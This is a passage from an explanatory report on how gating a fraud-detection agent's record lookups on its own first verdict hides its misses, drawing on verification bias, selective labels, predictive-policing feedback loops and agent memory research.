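In *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) simulated COVID-19 testing in 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 were infected. They assumed that a rapid test found 70% of infections and a laboratory test found 90%. The laboratory test alone found 18,000 infections. When only people with a positive rapid test got the laboratory test, the two tests together found 12,600, or 5,400 fewer. The benefit of requiring both was a drop in false positives from 1,600 to 48.

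For the bank, assume that the device history exposes 95% of frauds and wrongly condemns 2% of honest payments, and that its errors are independent of the agent's. The agent's label flags 160 of the 200 frauds and 490 honest payments, as before. Four policies then give these results:

| Policy | Lookups | Frauds caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged payment, with no lookups | 0 | 160 | 490 |
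| Look up flagged payments only (the gate) | 650 | 152 | 10 |
| Look up every payment and follow the history | 10,000 | 190 | 196 |
| Block flagged payments and look up the rest | 9,350 | 198 | 676 |

The gated system misses 48 frauds. Eight of them had histories that looked clean, and a better history tool might catch those. The agent never examined the histories of the other 40, so the system would catch only 160 frauds even with a perfect history tool. Raising the sensitivity of the first label from 80% to 90% would let it catch 171 with the current history tool.

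### The break-even price

Opening the history for every payment catches 38 more frauds, but it takes 9,350 more lookups and raises about 186 more false alarms. If each missed fraud costs the bank $500, the extra catches are worth $19,000, or $2.03 per extra lookup. If we leave out the cost of false alarms, the gate saves money only when a lookup costs more than about $2.

If a lookup is a 10-cent database query, for example, the gate saves $935 and forgoes $19,000, for a net cost of $18,065. If a lookup takes ten minutes of an analyst's time at $30 an hour, the gate saves $46,750 and is clearly worth having.

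False alarms lower the break-even price. If each one costs the bank $20 in staff time and customer annoyance, the extra 186 cost about $3,700, and the break-even price drops to $1.63. If each one costs $102, it drops to zero. This is because a cleared payment has only a 0.43% chance of being fraudulent (40 in 9,350), and a damning history raises that to about 17%, since it would turn up for 38 frauds and 186 honest payments. If blocking an honest customer costs enough, the bank should approve the payment despite a damning history, so the lookup can't change the decision and is worth nothing.

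This also gives the best argument for tying a gate to the verdict when the agent reasons badly. An agent that treats a damning history as near-proof of fraud would be right about 94% of the flagged payments with such a history, but wrong about five out of six of the cleared ones. A builder who can't get the agent to account for this difference may be better off keeping the gate.

The break-even price also depends heavily on how common fraud is. At the rate in Sharma's simulated data (0.129% instead of 2%), with everything else unchanged, a lookup on a cleared payment is worth about 13 cents before counting the cost of false alarms, and nothing once a false alarm costs more than about $6.50. A gate may therefore be sensible for ordinary small payments at realistic fraud rates. The amount at stake matters as much. In the 2% example, a lookup is worth about 57 cents if the possible loss is $140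 and about $20 if it is $5,000.

Even if the bank can make only a few lookups, the best place to use them depends on the cost of a false alarm. At $20 per false alarm, a lookup on a flagged payment is worth $8.62, over five times as much as one on a cleared payment, so the gate allows the more valuable lookups. But suppose that "blocking" only means texting the cardholder to confirm the purchase, at a cost of $5. A flagged payment with a clean history still has a 1.6% chance of being fraudulent, an expected loss of about $8. The bank should therefore send the text whatever the history shows, which makes all 650 permitted lookups worthless, while each barred lookup is worth about $1.93.

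### Correlated errors

All these figures assume independent errors, meaning that the history is as likely to expose a fraud that the agent cleared as one that the agent flagged. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, one of many medical papers to assume this, gives the usual reasons: it simplifies the mathematics, and manufacturers rarely report how the errors of different tests are related. The assumption is doubtful for fraud, because a thief careful enough to imitate the cardholder's usual spending may also be careful enough to take over the cardholder's own phone. The history would then miss the same frauds that the agent misses.

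If the history exposes 95% of all frauds, correlation can't change the result much. The history misses ten frauds. At worst, all ten are among the 40 that the agent cleared, and opening the gate catches 30 more frauds instead of 38. At best, none are, and it catches all 40. So the break-even price is between $1.60 and $2.14. In the best case for opening the gate, the gated system catches only 150 frauds. This matches a lower limit given by Broemeling (2011) in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*. The share of cases that two tests both catch can't be less than the sum of their sensitivities minus one.

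A bank with a gate, however, has histories only for flagged payments. It may know that the history exposes 95% of flagged frauds, but not what share of cleared frauds it would expose. A lookup is worth $1.07 if the history would expose half of the 40 missed frauds, and 21 cents if it would expose one in ten. The bank needs to know that share to decide whether to keep the gate, but it can't measure it while the gate is in place.

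Fanshawe and colleagues show how misleading it can be to assume that repeated tests err independently, using 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten had cancer, and the first test caught nine. If errors were independent, following up everyone who tested positive at least once should have caught 99% of cancers. The figure stayed at 90% because the second test missed the same patient as the first. One missed cancer is very little evidence, but the results were also clearly correlated among the 1,299 patients without cancer. Requiring both tests to be positive, as a gate does, would have caught eight cancers and cut false positives from 129 to 63.

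Repeating a test is close to the worst case, because whatever caused the first error will probably cause it again. Two tests that measure different things can fail in opposite circumstances. *Aggregating multiple test results* gives PCR and antibody tests for the coronavirus as an example. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then the virus may have cleared, so the PCR test is likely to be negative. In Sharma's experiment, only the account links exposed the ring transfers. If a bank's frauds resemble those transfers, the history is most valuable for the payments where the gate blocks access to it.

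### Why confidence is a poor guide

A gate is therefore harmless if no possible result would reverse the verdict, or if the lookup isn't worth making. Builders who let the agent look only when it is unsure may misjudge this, because the agent's confidence is at best an estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right. The value of a lookup also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how often the record would reveal it.

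In the example, an agent that reported 99.6% confidence in every cleared payment would be almost perfectly accurate about its own reliability, and a lookup would still be worth $2. Small errors in that confidence also greatly change the estimated value of a lookup. Before accounting for false alarms, a lookup is worth about 48 cents if the agent is rightly 99.9% sure, and $4.75 if it is rightly 99% sure. An agent would need to tell these two levels apart reliably before a builder could use its confidence to ration lookups.

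The agent also bases its confidence on what it has already read. The stolen $140 looks like a normal evening purchase, and the agent can be very sure it is one without knowing anything about the phone that made the payment.

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested how well language models judge their need for a tool. The researchers measured the tool's real benefit by comparing each model's performance without it and with compulsory use of it. They then compared that benefit with the model's own assessment of its need and with its decisions when it was free to choose. The three matched only partly. Models made calls that didn't help and skipped calls that would have, and a model's stated need did not consistently predict whether it used the tool. Compulsory calls sometimes made answers worse when the model didn't need them, so requiring every call wouldn't solve the problem either.

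Experience won't necessarily correct an agent's judgment. As *ToolGate* points out, a single run shows what happened with the call or without it, but never both. An agent that skips a lookup and approves a fraud doesn't learn what the lookup would have shown.

### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

Someone might still defend the gate by saying that the agent doesn't merely feel confident that most cleared payments are honest, but knows it. If it knows that a payment is honest, any record suggesting otherwise must be misleading, and it seems pointless to fetch misleading evidence. The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this thought into a paradox in a 1972 lecture. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out his argument, which runs as follows, where p is any statement that somebody knows:

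1. If you know p, know that p entails q, and conclude q on that basis, then you know q.
2. If p is true, any evidence against p is misleading, because it points to a false conclusion.
3. You know p, and you know that premise 2 is true.
4. Therefore you know that any evidence against p is misleading.
5. If you know that some kind of action leads to a result that you want above all to avoid, you should resolve now not to take any action of that kind.
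6. Being swayed by evidence against p would cost you a true belief, which is what you want above all to avoid. You should therefore resolve not to be influenced by any such evidence.

Each premise looks reasonable, but the conclusion is that one should never reconsider anything one knows. In the bank's case, that would justify removing the history tool as soon as the agent knows that a payment is honest.

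Gilbert Harman, who brought the paradox into print in 1973, replied that a person can lose knowledge by gaining new evidence ("getting that further evidence can change what I know"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of a driver who knows that the car is in the parking lot. A reliable colleague then reports seeing a car just like it being towed. Even if the car is still there, the driver no longer knows where it is after hearing the report, and so no longer knows that the report is misleading.

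This reply is enough to fault an agent that reads the history, sees a new phone and a reset password, and dismisses them because it has already labeled the payment "routine". The earlier label doesn't justify ignoring evidence the agent has since read.

But Harman's reply applies only once the evidence has arrived. Kripke pointed out that his own argument concerned a resolution made in advance, and that a quick-thinking dogmatist could prevent the evidence from arriving. Beddor imagines such a person hiring an "epistemic bodyguard" to keep it away. An enforced gate similarly protects an agent's verdict by blocking any evidence that could overturn it.

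Beddor answers this version of the argument with Good's theorem. People can know something without being completely certain of it, and as long as some doubt remains, free evidence has a positive expected value whenever it might change the decision, so avoiding it is irrational. This holds only when the evidence is free or nearly free, and it can be rational to stop when a lookup is expensive. A builder can therefore defend a gate by showing that lookups are expensive, but not by citing what the agent already knows.

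Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, thinks that this answer relies too much on probabilities, and offers one that doesn't need them. An agent choosing whether to look should ask which option would turn out better if the two led to different results. For a cleared payment, the results differ only if the history is damning. The agent's present belief that the payment is honest doesn't settle what to do in that case, because the agent might well give up the belief if it learned that the history was damning. If the belief would survive anything the history might plausibly contain, the agent has nothing to fear from looking. Either way, the belief doesn't justify barring the lookup.

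*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* instead accepts the conclusion. It argues that if all that matters is keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones, there may be nothing wrong with ignoring evidence against what one really knows. Even if that is correct, it doesn't help the bank. The agent might count as knowing that the 9,310 honest payments it cleared were honest, and the bank would lose nothing by leaving their histories closed. But the agent also cleared 40 frauds, which it can't know to be honest because they aren't. All 9,350 payments have the same label, so a gate that reads only the label will close every history.

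## Why the records make the first verdict look accurate

To find out how much harm its gate does, the bank would have to count the frauds that the agent misses. It would probably start with its own investigation files. With the gate in place, though, every file concerns a payment that the agent flagged, so the bank would be checking the agent's verdicts against a sample that leaves out the frauds it missed.

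### An empty row

For now, this report assumes that opening a history always shows whether a payment was fraudulent. The table compares the true figures for the 10,000 payments with what the bank would have on file under the gate alone and with an added check of a random 5% of the cleared payments.

| | True figures | On file, gate alone | On file, 5% of cleared payments checked |
|---|---|---|---|
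| Flagged and fraudulent | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Flagged and honest | 490 | 490 | 490 |
| Cleared and fraudulent | 40 | 0 | about 2 |
| Cleared and honest | 9,310 | 0 | about 466 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Specificity | 95% | 0% | 48.7% |

With only the gate in place, the bank knows of 160 frauds, and the agent flagged all of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Any agent that caught at least one fraud would appear to have the same sensitivity, however many it missed, because the bank can record a payment as a fraud only after the agent has flagged it.

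Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*, which distorts measured accuracy when the verdict affects which cases get checked against the truth. Mammography is a standard example, used in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (Broemeling, 2011). Doctors usually order a tissue examination after a positive mammogram, but usually not after a negative one. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021), checking only the positives makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

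Anybody would notice that something was wrong if the specificity were 0%. But a bank is more likely to count every unchecked payment as honest. Specificity is then 9,350 out of 9,840, or 95.0%, which is almost exactly right, while sensitivity stays at 100%. The share of flags that turn out to be fraud (160 of 650, or 24.6%) is also correct, because the bank checked every flagged payment. So a monthly report could contain several accurate figures and a badly wrong sensitivity. Without any assumption about the 9,350 unchecked payments, the files are compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 1.7% to 100%.

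Customer complaints fill in part of the empty row. If cardholders dispute 10 of the 40 missed frauds, the bank learns of 170 frauds and calculates the agent's sensitivity as 94%. Flagged payments get a full investigation, while cleared ones get only the weaker test of whether anybody complains. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, call this *differential* verification bias and warn that it can push estimates in either direction. When the positives get the stronger test, as they do here, Pavlou and colleagues expect the bias to inflate both sensitivity and specificity.

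### The Begg–Greenes correction

Checking 5% of the cleared payments hardly changes the apparent sensitivity. The sample of about 468 should contain two of the 40 misses, so the agent still appears to catch 160 of 162 frauds, or 98.8%. The figure stays high because the bank checks flagged payments at 20 times the rate of cleared ones. The agent flags four frauds for every one it clears, but among the frauds on file the ratio is 20 times higher, at 80 to one. The same imbalance lowers the apparent specificity. The agent clears 19 honest payments for every one it flags, but on file the ratio is 19 to 20.

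Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It uses Bayes' rule to combine what the bank knows about every payment (the label) with what it knows about only some of them (the truth):

1. The agent flagged 6.5% of all payments and cleared 93.5%.
2. Of the flagged payments that the bank checked, 24.6% were fraudulent. Of the cleared payments that it checked, 0.43% were.
3. Multiplying these figures, flagged frauds make up 1.6% of all payments and cleared frauds make up 0.4%.
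4. Sensitivity is therefore 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.4), or 80%.

Weighting each checked case by the inverse of its chance of being checked gives the same answer in fewer steps. Each flagged payment counts once, and each cleared payment in the sample counts 20 times. The two misses become 40, the 466 honest payments become roughly 9,310, and both sensitivity and specificity return to their true values.

The correction can reverse the conclusion about a test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients are scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among only the patients who had biopsies, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%.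 After correction, the figures are 57% and 91%, so a scan that seemed good at finding cancer is better at ruling it out in healthy people.

The correction assumes that, among payments with the same label, the chance of a check doesn't depend on whether the payment is fraudulent. Random selection guarantees this, but letting analysts choose doesn't. Suppose they pick 468 cleared payments that look odd to them and find 12 of the 40 frauds. Weighting by 20 would turn the 12 into 240 and put the agent's sensitivity at 40%, half the true figure. If they instead checked only long-standing local customers, because those files are easiest to read, and found nothing, the corrected sensitivity would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers mention an extended method for cases where the choice of what to check also depends on something besides the test result, such as a doctor's clinical findings, but it can adjust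 only for reasons that somebody recorded.

The correction cannot work if the gate is enforced without exceptions, because it divides by each payment's probability of being checked, and that probability is zero for every cleared payment.

### When a sample contains few misses

Even a properly random sample can mislead if it contains only a few misses. The bank expects to find two. If it finds one, the corrected sensitivity is 89%, and if it finds three, 73%. There is about a 13% chance that it finds none, and the corrected sensitivity is then 100%, the same as if the bank had checked nothing.

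Cronin and Vickers simulated this problem with a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The true value in their data was 0.750. They then hid the disease status of about 90% of the people, more often for those with low scores, and applied the correction. In five runs on the same data, the corrected value ranged from 0.550 to 0.852.

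The correction was right on average, with a mean of 0.758 over 2,000 runs. But the middle 95% of results ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Cronin and Vickers estimated that the 5,000-person study was about as precise as a fully checked study of 100 people.

Checking more people helped only if the checks reached people with low scores. When the simulation checked 60% of people but almost nobody in the lowest third or so, the results were as scattered as before, and the confidence intervals contained the true value even less often, 67% of the time. Checking only 10% of people, but spreading the checks more evenly, raised that to 93%. Similarly, a bank that investigates more flagged payments learns nothing about the ones it cleared.

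Cronin and Vickers give the example of a 2004 study of a self-collected swab for detecting cervical cancer. It reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because the researchers found no disease in the women whose negative results they checked. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. The usual way of estimating uncertainty, by repeatedly sampling from the study's own data, wouldn't have revealed this, because the samples can't contain a miss if the data have none. By contrast, a heart-scan study with 32 recorded misses reported a sensitivity of 65%, and changing the number of misses to 25 or 40 would have moved that figure by only about three points.

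Verification bias is well known in medicine, but studies haven't always dealt with it, and it is hard to say how common it is now. Cronin and Vickers summarize three older surveys, which counted different things. One found the bias in 15 of 42 pediatric studies from 1987 to 1989 (36%, though Cronin and Vickers print 40%). Another found that 51 of 112 studies of diagnostic tests published between 1978 and 1993 had corrected for it, with the share rising from 29% in the earliest years to 62% in the latest. A third found that only 10 of 25 studies of cancer tests from 1990 to 2003 mentioned it as a possible problem. More recently, Stahlmann and colleagues found 67 articles on how to handle a missing or imperfect reference test, and report that researchers regularly use the methods for missing ones.

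### Police officers and drug tests

A Los Angeles police program from the 1980s used almost the same rule as the payments gate, but with people making the verdicts. It trained some officers to judge whether a driver had taken drugs, and which ones, from the driver's pulse, eyes, balance and answers to questions. *Field Evaluation of the Los Angeles Police Department Drug Detection Procedure* (Compton, 1986), a study for the US road safety agency, compared the officers' judgments with blood tests.

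Officers examined 219 suspects and judged 18 to be free of drugs. Nobody took blood from those 18. Of the other 201 suspects, 173 gave blood, and 162 of those had taken a drug other than alcohol. Compton reported that when officers said such drugs were present, they were right 94% of the time.

Arranging these results like the bank's files gives a sensitivity of 162 out of 162 and a specificity of zero out of 11. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, points out that the 94% isn't evidence of skill either. Since 94% of the people who gave blood had drugs in it, officers deciding by coin toss would also have been right in about 94% of the cases where they said "drugs".

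Compton acknowledged that the study had "no way of estimating" how many drugged drivers the officers missed, because taking blood from everybody they examined was "an impossible task". The rule is also reasonable, since most people wouldn't want the police to take blood from drivers the officers have just decided are sober. But the missing figure is no less important to a court deciding how far to trust the officers.

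The officer's prediction also determined whether the laboratory tested for certain drugs. The laboratory screened every blood sample for alcohol and seven classes of drug, including cocaine, cannabis and PCP. But it tested for methaqualone, a sedative, and mescaline, a hallucinogen, only if the officer had predicted that drug. If a driver had taken mescaline and the officer wrote "PCP", the laboratory wouldn't look for mescaline, so its report couldn't show that the officer had missed it.

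The drugs on the standard panel give some idea of what such a rule can hide. The laboratory tested for cocaine whatever the officer had predicted, so Kane could cite a sensitivity for it, whereas nobody can calculate a comparable figure for mescaline. The sensitivity was only 19% for cocaine, compared with 91% for PCP, and even these figures are upper limits because they leave out the drivers whom officers had cleared.

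A later study in Arizona used the same kind of rule for a wider range of drugs. It reported that laboratory analysis supported the officers' decisions for 83.5% of specimens. By Kane's reading, officers correctly predicted the laboratory's findings in only 43% of subjects; the higher figure counted a decision as supported if the laboratory found one predicted drug, even when the officer had wrongly named another or missed a third. Kane's reading calls for some caution, because Kane reviewed the studies alone and has given expert testimony about police sobriety tests, for free or for a nominal fee. But Compton's own report confirms the rule about methaqualone and mescaline.

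An earlier laboratory study at Johns Hopkins University avoided the problem by giving volunteers known doses, so the experimenters knew what each person had taken regardless of what the officers decided. Officers rarely judged an undosed volunteer to be intoxicated. But at some doses of some drugs, they judged most of the volunteers who had taken the drug to be unaffected, which the street study could not have shown.

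### Selective labels

A blood test could have shown what the 18 cleared drivers had taken. In other settings, no test can supply the missing outcome, because it never happens. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced the term *selective labels* for data in which the true outcome is known only for cases that received a certain decision.

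The gap is most damaging when someone wants to know whether a new system would do better than the old one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. If the software would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, the company could check whether the software was right by looking up whether the borrower had repaid. If the software would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, the company couldn't check, because no loan had been made.

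Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method, *contraction*, that takes advantage of the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900. The strict judge releases 700, and 90 of those fail to return. To find out whether a computer model would have chosen better than the strict judge:

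1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows which of them returned.
2. Have the model rank the 900 by risk, and treat the 200 riskiest as detained. That leaves 700, the same number that the strict judge released.
3. Count how many of those 700 failed to return. Suppose that it was 70.
4. Compare the failures, which are 70 per 1,000 defendants for the model and 90 for the strict judge. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance, so the model appears to have chosen better.

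The method doesn't require anyone to guess what a detained defendant would have done, but it can't evaluate a model more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also leaves that judge's 100 detained defendants in detention, even if the model would have released some of them.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), using the near-random assignment of cases to judges along with other methods. In their simulation, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42% without increasing crime.

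A version of the payments agent that opens more histories corresponds to a lenient judge. If the bank randomly sent some payments to a version that flagged twice as many, the additional frauds it found would be ones that the usual version misses. A bank with only one agent and one gate can't make this comparison.

Newer methods extract more information from such comparisons. D'Amour explains a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomly give some human decision-makers advice from an AI system. With suitable weights for each kind of error, researchers can calculate exactly how much the advice changes the decision-makers' performance, even though nobody sees what refused applicants would have done. For an AI system deciding alone, they can calculate only an upper and a lower limit. These limits are further apart when the system would have accepted more of the applicants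 whom the humans refused. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when differences between decision-makers are enough for an exact answer and when they give only limits.

### Why prediction can't simply fill the gap

The recorded outcomes may not reliably predict the missing ones. If 10% of released defendants with a certain age and criminal record fail to return, detained defendants with the same age and record might still have failed to return at a different rate had they been released.

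The judge may have seen something that isn't in the data. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge releases the 60 who came to court with a supportive family, and six of them fail to return. The judge jails the 40 who came alone, 16 of whom would have failed to return. Based on the released defendants, the prediction for the whole group is 10 failures, but the true number is 22 if everyone is released. Adding more defendants doesn't help, because the error comes from information that nobody recorded.

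De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the usual adjustments can fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker saw. Inverse weighting requires every kind of case to have some chance of being labeled, and some kinds have none. If every judge detains people accused of murder, the data contain no released murder suspects. A model trained on the labeled cases estimates how likely the outcome is among cases where the decision-maker's choice revealed it, and extrapolates to the rest.

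As D'Amour notes, engineers usually know exactly what information an automated system received, so hidden impressions like the judge's are less of a worry with an AI agent. But software also tends to be more consistent than a group of judges, which makes a lack of comparable cases more likely. If the payments agent labels every small evening purchase in the cardholder's own currency "routine", the bank has no investigated payments of that kind to compare with the thief's $140 purchase.

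De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using consistency in human decisions to fill the gap. They studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The county learns whether a child was later placed outside the home only if staff investigated the call. For calls that staff had less than a 5% chance of investigating, the researchers added the staff's judgment to the training data as if it were the true outcome. This made little difference on the county's real data because there were few such calls. The researchers also tested a partly artificial version of the data in which the staff's confident rejections were correct by design. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the rejected ones, and testing it only on investigated calls would not have revealed the problem.

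Their remedy works if the experts' agreement reflects knowledge, but they acknowledge that it may instead reflect a shared misconception. The remedy would be circular for the payments agent. The agent consistently clears purchases like the thief's, so the bank would record them all as honest, including the 40 frauds.

### Recording the untested as negative

Many databases record unchecked cases as negative, even though nobody decided that they should. A fraud field, for example, starts at "no" and stays there until an investigation changes it. If some groups are tested less often than others and untested people are recorded as negative, more true cases are missing from the data for the less-tested groups. Researchers call this *disparate censorship*.

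Suppose the bank's 10,000 payments come equally from two groups of customers, A and B, with the same amount of fraud in each. The agent is better at spotting fraud in group A, perhaps because its developers had seen more fraud like that group's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds | 100 | 100 |
| Histories opened | 400 | 250 |
| Frauds found | 90 | 70 |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
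| Sensitivity on file | 100% | 100% |
| Fraud rate on file | 1.8% | 1.4% |

The totals are the same as before, but 30 of the 40 misses are now in group B, and the bank's files don't show this. The agent appears to catch every fraud in both groups. Group B also appears to have less fraud, which would seem to justify opening fewer of its histories. A model retrained on these files would learn the same false pattern.

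The bank can still make some comparisons without knowing which cleared payments were fraudulent. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can always compare how often each group receives a given decision. The bank can see that it opened 8% of group A's histories and 5% of group B's, and that 28% of the flags in group B turned out to be fraud, compared with 22.5% in group A. This could be because the agent requires stronger grounds to flag a payment from group B, or because fraud in group B is easier to tell apart from honest spending.

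To find out which, the bank needs to check cleared payments in each group. A single correction for all customers would give 80%, which is right overall but wrong for both groups. Splitting the 5% sample by group would leave very few missed frauds, on average 0.5 from group A and 1.5 from group B. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* instead uses a model to predict the missing outcomes and measures fairness on the completed data. For the bank, that model would have to learn what fraud looks like in group B from the 70 cases that the agent could already detect.

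## How the error persists when a system learns from its own findings

So far, the payments agent has applied a fixed idea of fraud, but many systems change as they work. A bank might retrain its model every month on confirmed frauds, or let the agent keep notes on past cases and read them before new ones. Learning could correct a bad verdict, but under the gate the agent learns only from histories that its earlier verdicts allowed it to open, so its practice comes from the 160 frauds it already catches rather than the 40 it misses.

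### The urn model of predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to forecast where police should patrol. Officers then find crime where they patrol, and the software treats those finds as new evidence. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce this loop to an urn of colored balls. One officer covers two areas, with red balls standing for area A and black balls for area B. Each day follows the same steps:

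1. Draw a ball at random, note its color and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the area of that color.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add one more ball of that color. Otherwise leave the urn as it is.

The share of red balls is the system's estimate of how much of the crime happens in A. The model favors the software by assuming that the officer finds crime at the true rate in whichever area is drawn. The only flaw is that nobody finds any crime in the other area.

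Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. The correct share of patrols for A is then 50%, but the urn does not tend toward it. The share settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 200 red balls and 100 black, perhaps because police used to patrol A more, A's share will almost certainly end up between 60% and 73%, so A will keep getting about twice as many patrols as the other area.

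If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the correct share for A is 10/21, or 47.6%. When the urn is at exactly that share, the chance that the next new ball is red is only 45.2%, because B has both a higher crime rate and more visits. New balls therefore pull A's share below the correct value, and at every lower share they pull it down further. Ensign and colleagues prove that the system settles on B with probability 1, and in the limit the officer never visits A.

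That result assumes the process runs forever, and the shares can take a very long time to approach it. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each color, A's share would typically take more than 350 years of daily visits to fall to 40%. Over any realistic period, the starting counts and luck would matter more than the one-point difference in crime. The shares change faster when the difference in crime is larger or old balls are removed sooner. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two regions of Oakland, California, gradually removing old balls from the urn. The correct share for the busier region was 56.7%, but within 1,000 days the officer was going there almost every time.

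PredPol, a commercial predictive policing system, borrowed its formula from research on earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays an explanation of why the formula suits earthquakes better: "you have seismographs everywhere", so the instruments record a quake whether or not anybody predicted it.

Residents' reports are the nearest thing that police have to seismographs, since people can call from an area with no patrol. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn and derive a formula for the long-run share. It gives the following results if residents report crime in proportion to the true rates:

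| Crime rates in A and B | Weight given to reports | Correct share for A | Long-run share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | None | 47.6% | 0% |
| 10% and 11% | 10% | 47.6% | 37.6% |
| 10% and 11% | 50% | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| 10% and 30% | 50% | 25.0% | 17.7% |

Reports stop the runaway feedback, and when the areas are similar, giving the reports enough weight nearly removes the error. The error remains substantial when the areas differ a lot, which is also when a forecast would be most useful.

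Bias may grow less consistently in real data than in the urn model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three systems on crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew in most scenarios, but not in those where a change in the pattern of crime drew police attention to different neighborhoods.

### Correcting the counts

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, at 10%, and the officer spends 90 days out of 100 in A. The officer will find about nine crimes in A and one in B, a ratio that comes entirely from the patrol schedule. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding finds at random, more often in the area that gets more visits. The system keeps 10% of the finds from A and 90% of those from B, leaving an average of 0.9 from each area.

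In the urn, the correction takes one extra step. After a find, draw a second ball, and add the new ball only if the two colors differ. If x is the share of red balls, the chances on any day are:

- Adding a red ball: x × (crime rate in A) × (1 − x)
- Adding a black ball: (1 − x) × (crime rate in B) × x

Both lines contain x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio of the two crime rates, whatever the urn holds. With rates of 10% and 11%, the share of red balls moves to 47.6% and stays there. The same filter worked on PredPol without any change to the software. In 300 simulated one-year runs, PredPol's unfiltered forecasts varied widely from run to run, while the filtered ones stayed around the correct ratio, though with a lot of noise.

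This correction uses the same idea as weighting each checked payment by the inverse of its chance of being checked, so it also fails if the officer never visits one of the areas. Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail too if what officers find doesn't reflect the true crime rates.

### Rules in an agent's memory

The correction requires a record of how likely the system was to make each observation, which an AI agent that learns by taking notes may not have. For example, it might write "small evening purchases in the cardholder's own currency are routine" and read that note before judging the next purchase.

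*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes *error reproduction*, in which an agent can relearn such a rule after somebody has deleted it. The agent acts on the rule, the software logs what the agent did, and the agent later draws new lessons from the log. Deleting the rule doesn't remove the behavior it caused from the log, so the agent may infer the same rule again. In the payments example, the log would show thousands of small evening purchases that the agent approved without finding any problem, because it opened none of their histories.

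Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on simulated household chores, online shopping and science tasks, using three language models and ten rounds of learning. Averaged over the nine combinations of task type and model, agents that stored only records of past attempts succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks. Agents that also stored the rules they had inferred succeeded on 49.3%, and did worse than the records-only agents in seven of the nine combinations. The best design succeeded on 59.9%. It kept the records, wrote fresh guidance when a task called for it and discarded that guidance afterwards. It also learned which kind of guidance to write, so discarding old rules may not account for the whole gain.

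The experiment found links between old and new rules that are consistent with error reproduction, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference error reproduction caused. The experiment's agents also found out whether each training task had succeeded, an advantage the payments agent lacks. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that has to grade itself can do further damage by storing a wrong answer with too high a score, which makes the agent more likely to retrieve that answer later.

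### One-sided feedback

The payments agent learns whether a payment is fraudulent only if it first predicts fraud. This is *one-sided feedback*, in which only one of the two possible predictions reveals the truth. Theorists call it the apple-tasting problem, after the example of a worker sorting apples in a packing plant. The worker tastes only the apples predicted to be rotten, which shows whether those predictions were right. The other apples go to market untasted, so the worker learns nothing about them. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) applies the problem to card fraud, where a bank gets immediate information about a transaction only by investigating it.

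A system that always follows its current best guess can get stuck on a wrong one. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) repeats a classic example. A learner tries two options once each, and by bad luck the better one gives a reward of 0 and the worse one a reward of 1. The worse option's average reward never falls to 0, so the learner keeps picking it and never tries the better one again.

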